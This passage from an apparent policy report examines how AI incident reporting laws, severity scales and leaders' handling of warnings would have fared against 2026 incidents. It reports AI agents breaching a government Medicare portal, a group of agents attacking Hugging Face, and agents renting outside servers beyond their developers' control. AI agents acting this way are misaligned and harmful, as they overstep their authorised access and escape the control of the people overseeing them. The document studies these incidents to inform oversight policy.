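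### What the reporting laws would have required

Four sets of rules appear relevant to these events. California's SB 53, the first American state law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has the AI Act and a voluntary code of practice that adds specific deadlines. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would update older rules for essential services.

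| Law | Who reports, and to whom | What counts | Deadline | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to California's Office of Emergency Services | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Only some cases of deception |
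| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Closely follows California | 72 hours | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code | Providers of models with "systemic risk", to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | No duty to report |
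| UK bill | Essential services, data centres and certain technology suppliers, to their regulator and the national cyber centre | Incidents with a significant impact, or likely to have one | 24 hours for a first notice, 72 for a full one | Partly, where harm is likely |

SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. The agent injured nobody, and the act uses "catastrophic" only for events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The clause that comes closest to covering a near miss applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare agent got round restrictions on somebody else's website. If the clause had applied, the report would have been due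 on 27 August, 15 days after 12 August and two weeks before OpenAI sent its email. OpenAI would have had to send the report to Sacramento, but not to Canberra.

New York's law was not yet in force and has much the same definition. Its shorter deadline would have given OpenAI until 15 August.

In Europe, it is unclear whether the rules applied at all. The act governs models placed on the EU market, but this was an internal OpenAI agent and the portal was Australian. The act's list of serious harms also does not obviously include reading unpublished statistics. The code sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. If both texts were read as broadly as possible, a report to Brussels would have been due by 17 August.

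The British bill instead places the duty to report on the organisation whose systems suffer the incident. A developer has no such duty unless it runs a regulated service itself. A public body like Services Australia would not automatically be covered. Even if it were, the agency could not have reported the incident before it read the email on 11 September. A 24-hour deadline would then have brought in national cyber officials on Saturday the 12th, three days earlier than they were actually brought in. The bill might therefore have shortened the nine days in government, but not the other 83.

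None of the four would clearly have required OpenAI to tell the people whose system its agent had entered. The definitions mostly apply only after injury or large-scale damage, and the reports go to the regulator's own government. A short rule would fit the case by requiring a developer that suspects its agent has entered an outside system to tell the owner within a day or two and send a copy to a national contact point. Apollo Research's existing proposal is close to this, but the notice, due within 24 hours of discovery, would go to the relevant agency rather than the owner. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome mandatory reporting, which Australia is considering. It may find this easy to support because it has already notified more than 100 organisations around the world.

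### Scoring an attack before anyone can explain it

Once a report arrives, somebody has to decide how high to send it. American officials have a severity scale for cyber incidents, which they included in a draft update of the National Cyber Incident Response Plan in December 2024. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, summarises its six levels:

| Level | Colour | Meaning |
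|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant |
| 1 | Green | Unlikely to have wider consequences |
| 2 | Yellow | Could have wider consequences |
| 3 | Orange | Likely to have a measurable impact on national security, public safety, the economy or similar interests |
| 4 | Red | Likely to have significant consequences |
| 5 | Black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives |

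Level three matters most in practice because it is the threshold for a "significant" incident. Under arrangements in place since 2016, federal agencies form a special group to coordinate the response once an incident reaches that level.

No published source gives an official score for the July attack, but the definitions allow an estimate. On 27 June, when OpenAI's tool raised its alert, the activity would have been white, because nobody had confirmed what it was and it had not yet reached Hugging Face. On 16 July green would have been defensible, since Hugging Face had lost a limited amount of internal data and had found no tampering with its public models. Yellow is the better answer, because many other organisations build on those models and successful tampering could have spread to them. The later findings about 41 servers and hundreds of agents are more alarming, but they do not clearly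 raise the score to orange, because the damage was still confined to a few companies and most of the alarm was about what such agents might do next time.

The attack that OpenAI calls the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorization would therefore have ranked one level below the point at which the government normally coordinates a response. That seems about right for an ordinary data theft, but it is a poor result if the scale is meant to involve the right people while a threat is still unclear.

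The scale's worst flaw is its white level, which puts events that turned out not to matter in the same category as events nobody has checked. Suppose a developer calls to report that a model may have copied itself to an outside server, and says its engineers need a day to find out. If it has, the event might deserve orange or worse, but on the day of the call it is white because it is unconfirmed. Level five does refer to an imminent threat, but an official can use it only by naming what is under threat, which the engineers are still trying to find out.

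Services Australia had the same problem with a simpler scale. The written submission to the minister described the breach as "low impact" and without regulatory implications. Within a week the prime minister had raised the breach with OpenAI's chief executive and announced a task force.

A duty officer could record two severity levels, one for the harm so far and one for the worst outcome the evidence cannot yet rule out. The entry for the Hugging Face attack on 16 July might then have read "yellow, possibly orange, attacker unknown". A wide gap between the two levels would itself trigger a call to a specialist. People would sometimes exaggerate the second level to get attention, and a supervisor would have to push back, but the record would show the uncertainty.

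The scale is unlikely to change soon. Public consultation on the draft plan closed on 14 February 2025, but Matthews was still calling the update a draft in late November 2026. The latest final version of the US plan for responding to major cyber incidents still seems to be the one from 2016.

### The protocol Washington is drafting

The day after Anthropic told the State Department about the visa forms, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said AI companies had a national security obligation to notify the government and repair harm, and that doing so was not voluntary. Aydogan (2026) notes in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Congress had not passed a law creating such an obligation.

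On 15 October the task force assigned Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting system. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safeguards). The adoption of the group's charter that day also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling the government's approach to AI.

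Michael described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI safety and agreed dates for outside auditors, internal controls and board reviews. The milestones reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* do not include a notification protocol. As far as the public record shows, companies were by then under orders to report immediately but had no published threshold, form or address for doing so.

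The lack of a single address for reports could cause serious delay. The voluntary federal practices of 16 October call for developers to share details of control incidents and near misses with two centres, one at NIST and one at the National Security Agency. They also include a reminder of any legal duty to report cyber incidents to CISA, as The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains. Michael's system would come out of the Defense Department, so a company with a runaway agent on a Friday night could have four places to call. One number, with a duty officer who passes the message on, would be better. The Medicare email shows what can happen when a message goes to the wrong inbox.

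The practices improve on the state laws by including near misses and asking developers to keep channels open for reports from outsiders. According to CNA, independent researchers discovered some of the 2026 breakouts before the companies disclosed them.

### Legal protection for companies that report

Reporting carries legal risk. Days before OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company, and 15 state attorneys general had already written to demand more details. A lawyer could reasonably advise the next developer to finish its own investigation before speaking to anyone, which is roughly what OpenAI did with Medicare.

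The administration has begun to offer liability relief, although accounts differ on who would get it. According to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, officials at the 12 November meeting urged agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed. These groups have different things to disclose, so protecting Hugging Face from its regulators would not encourage OpenAI to report.

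Companies also want to keep the protection they have under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December 2026. The act shields businesses from wiretapping or surveillance rules that might otherwise apply when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find. This makes it safer for companies to warn one another about attackers, but Congress did not write the act for a company reporting that its own product carried out an attack.

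A blanket promise not to punish developers who report incidents would go too far, because a developer could run a careless test, report the result promptly and escape punishment. A narrower rule would probably be enough if it barred enforcers from using the report itself as evidence but let them investigate the conduct by other means. California offers a smaller protection by exempting incident reports from its public records law, so that a company can describe a weakness to the government without making it public.

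### More reports, more noise

Even honest and prompt reports can do harm if there are too many to read. OpenAI's staff saw the alert of 27 June but misjudged it. Officials would probably misjudge more alerts, because they would receive them from several companies and know less about the systems involved.

An example with made-up figures shows how false alarms can overwhelm senior officials. Suppose developers send 200 reports a month, two of which describe something dangerous. The duty officers escalate both, along with one in 20 of the rest by mistake. Senior officials then see about 12 cases a month, which is tolerable. If a new law widens the definition of what must be reported and brings in 2,000 reports a month, still with two real dangers, the same officers will escalate about 102, and by the second month senior officials will have stopped reading them carefully.

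Reports are already increasing in related areas. The British prime minister said the national cyber centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026). The NIST centre that would receive the American reports has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

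The objection is a reason not to send every report to the same desk with the same urgency, but it is a weaker reason not to collect them. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. Reports of near misses are valuable for this even if nobody reads them until the end of the month. In May, agents left each other short, odd notes asking for files. One report of this would have looked trivial, but several from different companies might have started an inquiry.

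Developers could do most of the sorting by stating in each report whether the agent is still running, whether it has left the company's systems, whether the company can stop it, and whether it has entered a system that belongs to someone else. On 12 August the Medicare agent was no longer active but had been inside a government portal, which warrants a message to the portal's owner that week, copied to the national contact. An agent that is still running outside the company, and that the company cannot stop, warrants a phone call at any hour, without waiting to find out why it happened.

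## Why leaders discount warnings

A minister can receive a warning in time, understand it and still do nothing. People who study warnings about war call this the warning-response gap. PeaceLab's *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020) draws a parallel with Covid-19, when critics accused leaders in the United States and Britain of recklessly ignoring experts. It adds that the experts who give warnings also need to do better.

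In *Anticipating Surprise*, Cynthia Grabo, who worked on warning for American intelligence for decades, also put much of the responsibility on the person giving the warning. She held that a warning does not exist until an analyst has conveyed it to a policymaker who knows he has been warned. By that standard, a cautious paragraph on page nine of a daily report is not a warning, even if it proves correct. A review of the field by the National Intelligence University (2024) similarly describes warning as communication meant to prompt and enable a response.

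*Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019) asks why foreign-policy makers accept some warnings of violent conflict and ignore or disbelieve others. The warner has to get an official's attention, change what the official believes, and then get the official to commit people and money. A warning can fail at any of these steps. OpenAI's email about Medicare at first got no one's attention, while many other warnings get plenty of attention but lead to no action.

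Treating warnings as a matter of persuasion has a drawback, because persuasive people are often wrong. Officials hear far more warnings than they can act on, so they have to reject most of them.

### Recognising a warner who is right

Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who both worked on the staff of the US National Security Council, tried to help officials decide which warnings to heed. Their 2017 book *Warnings* studied "Cassandras", experts who foresaw a disaster but could not convince anyone. Clarke told Big Think that they look at the warner, the decision-maker, the issue and the critics.

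Their typical Cassandra is a proven expert who works from data, feels personally responsible for raising the alarm, and may be irritating. The warning is often about something that has never happened before or seems too large to take in. The decision-makers are busy or think the problem belongs to someone else. The critics may have built careers on the opposite view, or may say it is too early to decide.

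However, Clarke and Eddy built this list from people who had been right. Books about Cassandras cover only true warnings that leaders ignored. They leave out true warnings that leaders heeded, which may have left no disaster to write about. They also leave out false warnings, both those that leaders rightly ignored and those they acted on, such as the one behind the American swine flu vaccination campaign of 1976. Intelligence agencies have a related problem. The CIA concedes in *Strategic Warning* that its analysts learn about warning mostly from failures.

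In *Book review* (2018), Bayesian Investor credits the pair with above-average skill at choosing which warnings to investigate, but is not convinced that they explained how they did it.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose one serious warning in 50 is right, and that nine in ten of the right warnings come from a data-driven expert whom colleagues dismiss, as do three in ten of the wrong ones. A warning from such an expert is then right about 6% of the time. That is three times the starting rate of 2%, which is enough to justify a phone call and perhaps a week of somebody's attention, but not closing a company. Nobody knows the real proportions, because nobody has collected the false warnings.

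Clarke and Eddy also applied their list to people whose warnings nobody could yet check, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned about artificial intelligence. The list can help an official notice a bad reason for dismissing him, though it cannot establish whether he is right.

### Nothing to picture

*On Anticipating Surprise* (Hoffman, 2018) cites the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that planners tend to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) describes a case involving California's levees that offers some evidence for this.

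In January 2005 experts were calling the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the state did little on a large scale. That August, Hurricane Katrina broke the levees in New Orleans, and Californians watched the city flood. The engineers' case for flood control in California had hardly changed, but the next year voters agreed to borrow $4.1 billion for it, with 64% in favour. Support reached 67% in Los Angeles County, which most of the work would not directly protect.

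The effect does not seem to last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection as their top concern. That is a steep drop for a city that lies partly below sea level, although the pollsters asked different questions and repairs already under way may explain some of it.

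People who warn about losing control of AI have no footage of a past disaster, like the flooding of New Orleans, to show leaders. This makes it harder to persuade leaders, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

### Experts who disagree, and experts who agree too easily

When specialists disagree, waiting looks responsible, and sometimes it is. But a leader who simply sides with the majority can make a serious mistake, because the majority may all be relying on the same guess.

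In the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, CIA analysts repeatedly judged that Iraq was unlikely to start a war in the near term. According to the CIA, they based this on the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its long war with Iran. Charles Allen, the US intelligence official responsible for warning, issued a warning of war in late July. This contradicted the prevailing view among intelligence analysts, and Arab leaders were assuring President George H. W. Bush that Saddam Hussein was bluffing.

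When ten analysts share one untested assumption, their agreement provides about as much evidence as one analyst's opinion. A policymaker who hears only that most of them expect peace cannot know that they share the assumption. Grabo had made a similar point about warning in general, which she did not think analysts could produce by majority consensus.

AI experts disagree publicly, so a leader who prefers to wait can always find a respectable expert who recommends waiting.

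### Who benefits from the warning

People also discount warnings when the messenger seems to have something to gain. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* reports that voters are less likely to support spending on climate adaptation and mitigation if they think policymakers will benefit from the decision.

Officials can also discount a warning because of who gives it. Beginning in 2000, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets, that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. In James Altucher's *RP Eddy How to Discover the Secrets in Life*, Eddy says officials thought Markopolos was obnoxious and did not listen. They also had a better reason to doubt him, because he worked for a competitor of Madoff's when he first wrote to them. The fraud lasted until December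 2008.

Yet an important part of his case did not depend on his manners or his employer. Madoff claimed to trade more options than existed in the market, and the regulator could have checked that with the exchanges. Officials are right to be suspicious of an interested party, but they can reserve that suspicion for claims nobody else can verify and test the rest. The AI companies that issued warnings in 2026 met the same distrust, since a developer that calls its own product dangerous may be advertising it, or hoping for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Officials can check some of these companies' claims too, for example by asking a server's owner whether an agent rented it.

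### A full agenda

Leaders may believe a warning and still not get round to acting on it. *No End to National Security Surprises*, published in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune, argues that US intelligence agencies put most of their analytic effort into immediate requests from harried policymakers, which leaves little for dangers that are merely possible.

A new emergency can displace preparation for other threats. Excluding firefighting grants, the US federal government spent $1.59 per person on preparing for natural disasters in the three years before the 2000 election, and 53 cents in the three years before the 2004 election. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. Such a shift can happen without any official concluding that hurricanes have become less dangerous. Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, although the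 missing money would not necessarily have gone to New Orleans.

### What voters reward

Politicians who do prepare may gain no votes for it. Healy and Malhotra tested this on the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For each of about 3,100 counties, they added up federal disaster spending over the three years before each election, separating relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when either kind of spending rose there. They controlled for lasting differences between counties and for the national mood in each election year, so a county that always floods and always votes Republican does not distort the result.

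Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person went with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points for the party, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, but each dollar prevented an estimated $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle. Over all later years, it prevented an estimated $15, assuming that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that flood defences lose 6% of their value annually. Between 1985 and 2004, the government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

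The $15 figure is an average, and governments probably tackle the most urgent projects first, so the next dollar would prevent less damage. But it would have to prevent far less for the spending pattern to make sense.

Healy and Malhotra also tried to find out why voters behave this way. Short memories do not seem to be the reason, since spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over all three years. Voters ignored both large and small preparedness projects, even those that began and ended under the same president. They rewarded relief spending only when it was paid directly to individuals. Only 0.4% of preparedness money was paid that way, so the study cannot show whether voters dislike preparation or just prefer direct payments. It also did not measure press coverage.

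That last gap matters because voters cannot reward what they have never heard of. In *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue that other scholars have wrongly concluded from election results that the public is indifferent to prevention. In 2021 they asked 2,932 American adults whether the government should put disaster prevention or relief first, and 69% chose prevention, while 20% chose relief. They also described imaginary governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention won a governor over three times as much extra support as spending more on relief. A second survey in 2023 again found strong support for prevention, so Covid does not explain the earlier result.

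Surveys slightly overstate support for prevention. The respondents were not a random sample, and the researchers told them exactly what each governor had done, which ordinary voters aren't told. The two studies are compatible if people like prevention when they know about it but usually don't know about it. A FEMA programme of the late 1990s offers weak evidence for this. It gave 57 communities up to $1 million each to prepare with local businesses and community leaders. The president's party did slightly better in those communities in 2000 than elsewhere, though other differences between the places could explain that.

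The dispute may not matter much to a leader deciding what to do about a warning. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief. A politician who believes this has the same incentive to wait whether or not it is true. It is also harder to win support for AI preparedness than for flood defence, because voters can see a levee but don't see a duty officer with a phone and a list of cloud companies until he is needed.

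### The atomic warning of 1939

All of these obstacles except the electoral one appear in the best-known warning about an untried technology, Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter took ten weeks to reach Roosevelt, and the government took another two years to make a serious decision.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would use the discovery to make a bomb. He had no access to the White House, so in the summer of 1939 he recruited Albert Einstein, the most famous scientist, and Alexander Sachs, an economist at the Lehman investment firm who knew President Franklin Roosevelt.

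Szilard largely drafted the letter, dated 2 August, and Einstein signed it. Einstein wrote that a nuclear chain reaction in a large mass of uranium might become possible in the immediate future, and that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable, though much less certain. He asked Roosevelt only to appoint someone to keep the government in touch with the physicists, look after the supply of uranium ore, and help speed up experiments, partly with money from private donors.

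Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, and Sachs did not get his meeting with Roosevelt until 11 October. He read aloud his own summary, which covered electric power and medicine before bombs. Roosevelt saw the point anyway. He remarked that Sachs wanted to make sure the Nazis didn't blow them up, and told an aide that the matter required action.

The resulting committee consisted of an army officer, a naval officer and Lyman Briggs, who ran the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). They met the physicists on 21 October. The army officer openly scorned wonder weapons, but the physicists left with a promise of $6,000, mainly to buy graphite for an experiment. On 1 November the committee reported to Roosevelt that a bomb was possible but unproven. The White House replied that the president wished to keep the report on file. The $6,000 arrived in February 1940.

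*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) argues that warnings can fully succeed, completely fail, or fall anywhere in between. Einstein's letter to Roosevelt belongs somewhere in the middle. Roosevelt believed enough of it to act, and he gave the physicists roughly what it requested, but Einstein had not specified what should happen next if the experiments went well.

Little happened next. In June 1940 a new defence research committee under the engineer Vannevar Bush took over the uranium work, and that autumn it gave the team at Columbia University $40,000. American researchers were thinking mostly about nuclear power. Some of the caution was reasonable, because nobody in Washington had seen a convincing account of how to make a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry.

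In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum on how to build a uranium bomb. They calculated that a bomb of pure uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, would need only about a pound of it. Their figure was too low, but it cut the estimate from tons to an amount a person could lift. The British government formed a committee, code-named MAUD, to check the idea, and the committee finished its report in July 1941.

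| | Einstein's letter, August 1939 | MAUD report, July 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Chain reaction in a large mass of uranium | Two pieces of uranium-235, each too small to explode alone, driven together at high speed |
| Quantity | Perhaps too heavy for an aircraft | About 25 pounds of uranium-235 |
| Effect | Might destroy a port and its surroundings | Equal to about 1,800 tons of TNT |
| Timetable | None for a bomb | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 |
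| Request | A go-between, ore, and funds for experiments | A high-priority project, with a plant costing about £5 million |

Even this nearly came to nothing, because Briggs had locked the committee's papers in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who worked in Birmingham, flew to the United States in late August, discovered what had happened, and visited the leading American physicists himself. Bush received the final report on 3 October. Six days later he took the case to Roosevelt, who told him to find out whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost. Roosevelt approved construction in 1942.

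Other things besides the report had changed since 1939. France had fallen, Britain had become a close partner, and chemists in California had made plutonium, another possible bomb material. Bush also had the president's trust and ran the organisation that would do the work, whereas Sachs was a banker with an interest in the subject. Still, Bush needed something definite to bring to the meeting, and the report gave him a mechanism, a quantity and a date. With these, Roosevelt could order people to check the claim and could see what harm a year's delay might do.

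### Where the atomic case misleads

Szilard and Sachs urged a government on the edge of war to get a weapon before its enemy did, so a president who believed them stood to gain by acting. People who warn about loss of control usually want the government to slow or stop work that earns money and that rivals may continue. If they succeed, the leader has no visible result to point to. The MAUD report was also close to a construction plan, and an equally precise report about a dangerous AI capability might persuade a president to fund its development.

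Physicists could measure how uranium behaves and calculate how much a bomb would need. Nobody can make comparable calculations for an AI system that might escape control, so an official who waits for estimates as specific as 25 pounds of uranium and a bomb by the end of 1943 may not get them until after a system has escaped.

The fear that prompted the American bomb program, that Germany would build an atomic bomb first, turned out to be largely mistaken. In early 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and by the end of 1944 American investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one. Szilard was right about the physics but overestimated Germany's chances of building a bomb first. The case therefore does not show that leaders should believe scientists on every point, though Roosevelt could hardly have known in 1939 that the fear was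 mistaken.

### What a briefing should contain

Sachs gave Roosevelt a claim and a request, but no odds, no deadline and no test that would justify doing more. A useful briefing on a suspected danger has six parts and fits on one page. The example below is made up.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | An AI agent from a developer's test may be running on servers that it rented outside the company. |
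| Confidence | About 40%. Payment records show the rental, but nobody has seen the agent on the servers. |
| Dissent | The developer's head of testing thinks an employee rented them and forgot to record it. |
| Decision needed | Ask two cloud companies to suspend the accounts and preserve the data. |
| Deadline | 6 pm today. The accounts can rent more servers tonight. |
| What would change the adviser's mind | An employee confirms the booking, or the data shows no sign of the agent. |

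A warning should describe one event that somebody could check. "AI poses growing risks to national security" is true enough, but a minister can only agree with it.

Analysts should state their confidence in numbers because readers interpret vague words differently. In 1951 American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the senior people responsible, had meant odds of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the wording. The CIA's *Limits of Prediction* advises analysts to tell policymakers about uncertainties as well as give probabilities. In the example, the sentence after the 40% estimate is necessary because it explains what is uncertain.

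A briefing that reports dissent should give the reason for it and, where possible, name the dissenter. A leader can use "some experts disagree" as an excuse to wait. If the briefing says "the head of testing thinks an employee did it", someone can call the head of testing to follow up. The briefing should also mention any personal or financial interest on either side. The head of testing, for example, might be protecting the department.

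The adviser should ask for a decision the leader can make, in proportion to the odds. At 40%, suspending two accounts is easy to defend and reverse, unlike shutting down the developer. The deadline should be when the action would stop working, even if the next scheduled meeting is later. If waiting would do no harm, the adviser should say so, because leaders soon learn to ignore people who call everything urgent.

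Advisers most often leave out what would change their minds, perhaps because stating it feels like weakness. Stating it also forces them to find the assumption their judgement depends on. An analyst in early 1990 could have written that the forecast of peace depended on Iraq being too exhausted to fight, and would be overturned if Iraqi armoured divisions gathered on the Kuwaiti border, which they began to do in mid-July.

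## How the AI warnings of 2026 reached Washington and London

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to work out how to control the pace of AI development. Sanger and Volz describe what seems to be the same letter, with more signatures, as a deliberate echo of Einstein's letter to Roosevelt. British ministers heard much the same warnings that summer and autumn. By December the White House had collected voluntary promises from the companies and set up a task force, and the British prime minister had told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance beyond human control.

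| 2026 | Washington | London |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | White House considers vetting new models | Ministers warn businesses about AI cyberattacks |
| Early summer | Trump orders voluntary 30-day reviews of new models | |
| Late July | AI companies' employees publish their letter | Andy Burnham becomes prime minister |
| 9–12 September | Trump says he has no concerns about extinction; Amodei calls for a slowdown | Burnham answers questions on AI in Parliament |
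| 29 September–4 October | Six companies sign an accord; Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | |
| 12 October | | Government announces preparations for incidents involving AI agents |
| 28–30 November | | Burnham calls developers, publishes the AI Security Institute's letter and makes his statement |

### What Washington heard

On 4 May, before the summer's break-ins, the New York Times reported that the White House was weighing an executive order on examining new AI models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) called this a meaningful shift for an administration that had spent its first year dismantling its predecessor's AI safety rules. Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model because of the cybersecurity risks.

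Early in the summer Trump signed an order that lets developers submit new models for a voluntary 30-day safety review. Sanger and Volz found it full of loopholes. For example, it does not cover open-source models, which many Chinese companies release. In August the White House discussed the tests with OpenAI and Anthropic but chose not to publish the details, according to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*.

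The employees' letter, which Zvi reprints in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, concerned a different danger. It warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together, in case that became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

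This was a modest request, like Einstein's, because it asked the president to prepare for a slowdown, not to order one. But that distinction was easy to lose, and by mid-September Sanger and Volz were summarising the scientists' appeal as a call for the industry to slow down, which is much easier for a president to refuse.

Three events in four days then brought the argument to a much wider audience. On Wednesday 9 September Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on keeping AI systems aligned with human goals, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had just resigned in protest at the race between the companies. On Thursday a reporter asked Trump whether he was concerned about human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, and turned to the danger of losing to China. On Saturday Dario Amodei, Anthropic's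 chief executive, published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman quickly supported him.

Some officials wanted to do more but were afraid of getting ahead of the president. Michael Garcia, who left a senior policy job at CISA in June, told Sanger and Volz that technology executives had phoned Trump to complain about possible new policies, and that officials had then changed or dropped them. Most members of Congress had seen AI mainly as a dispute over data centres. Coxon's resignation prompted Democrats and some Republicans to propose investigations, but no single committee could lead them.

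On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. The Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and dismisses it as self-regulation. The companies promised voluntary safety measures but did not explain how they would carry them out, according to Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026). They did not agree a timetable until 3 December, CNA reported.

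Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, 24 days after saying he had no concerns. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* says he had met the heads of the largest AI companies the previous week. He may not have changed his mind, because a president who cares mainly about beating China can still want American companies to keep their agents out of other people's computers.

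In October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that the accord's voluntary promises were not enough. They proposed a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a public register of serious incidents.

### What London heard

British prime ministers had been hearing from AI companies directly for three years. In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak at Downing Street that AI was advancing faster than they had expected. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the AI Security Institute to that meeting. The institute, a research organisation inside the science department, tests advanced models. By this spring its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

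Ministers were already worried about Mythos in the spring. On 15 April, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that new models could do hacking work that used to require rare expertise.

Burnham took office in the week of 20 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026), the same week OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. He gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table, and a photograph caption in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* describes Narayan as sitting in the "new Cabinet". If Narayan got the seat when the government was formed, Burnham probably made the decision knowing little about the attack, and certainly without knowing about the September warnings.

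A parliamentary committee, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, asked the government what the Hugging Face attack meant for British AI safety and whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. At Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about a Financial Times report that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep the country safe. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

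The Cabinet Office announcement of 12 October was more practical. Besides the work on responding to agents, the government said it would consider extending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover loss of control, and look at ways to identify and report near misses. It also planned to expand two pilot projects in which AI had helped find and fix more than a thousand weaknesses in government systems. Narayan told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like the Medicare breach.

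None of this yet placed a legal duty on developers. It also left the institute in an awkward position. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes a delicate path between keeping Britain in touch with developments abroad and answering louder calls for regulation. The institute relies on companies to let it test their models, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

### The letter of 29 November

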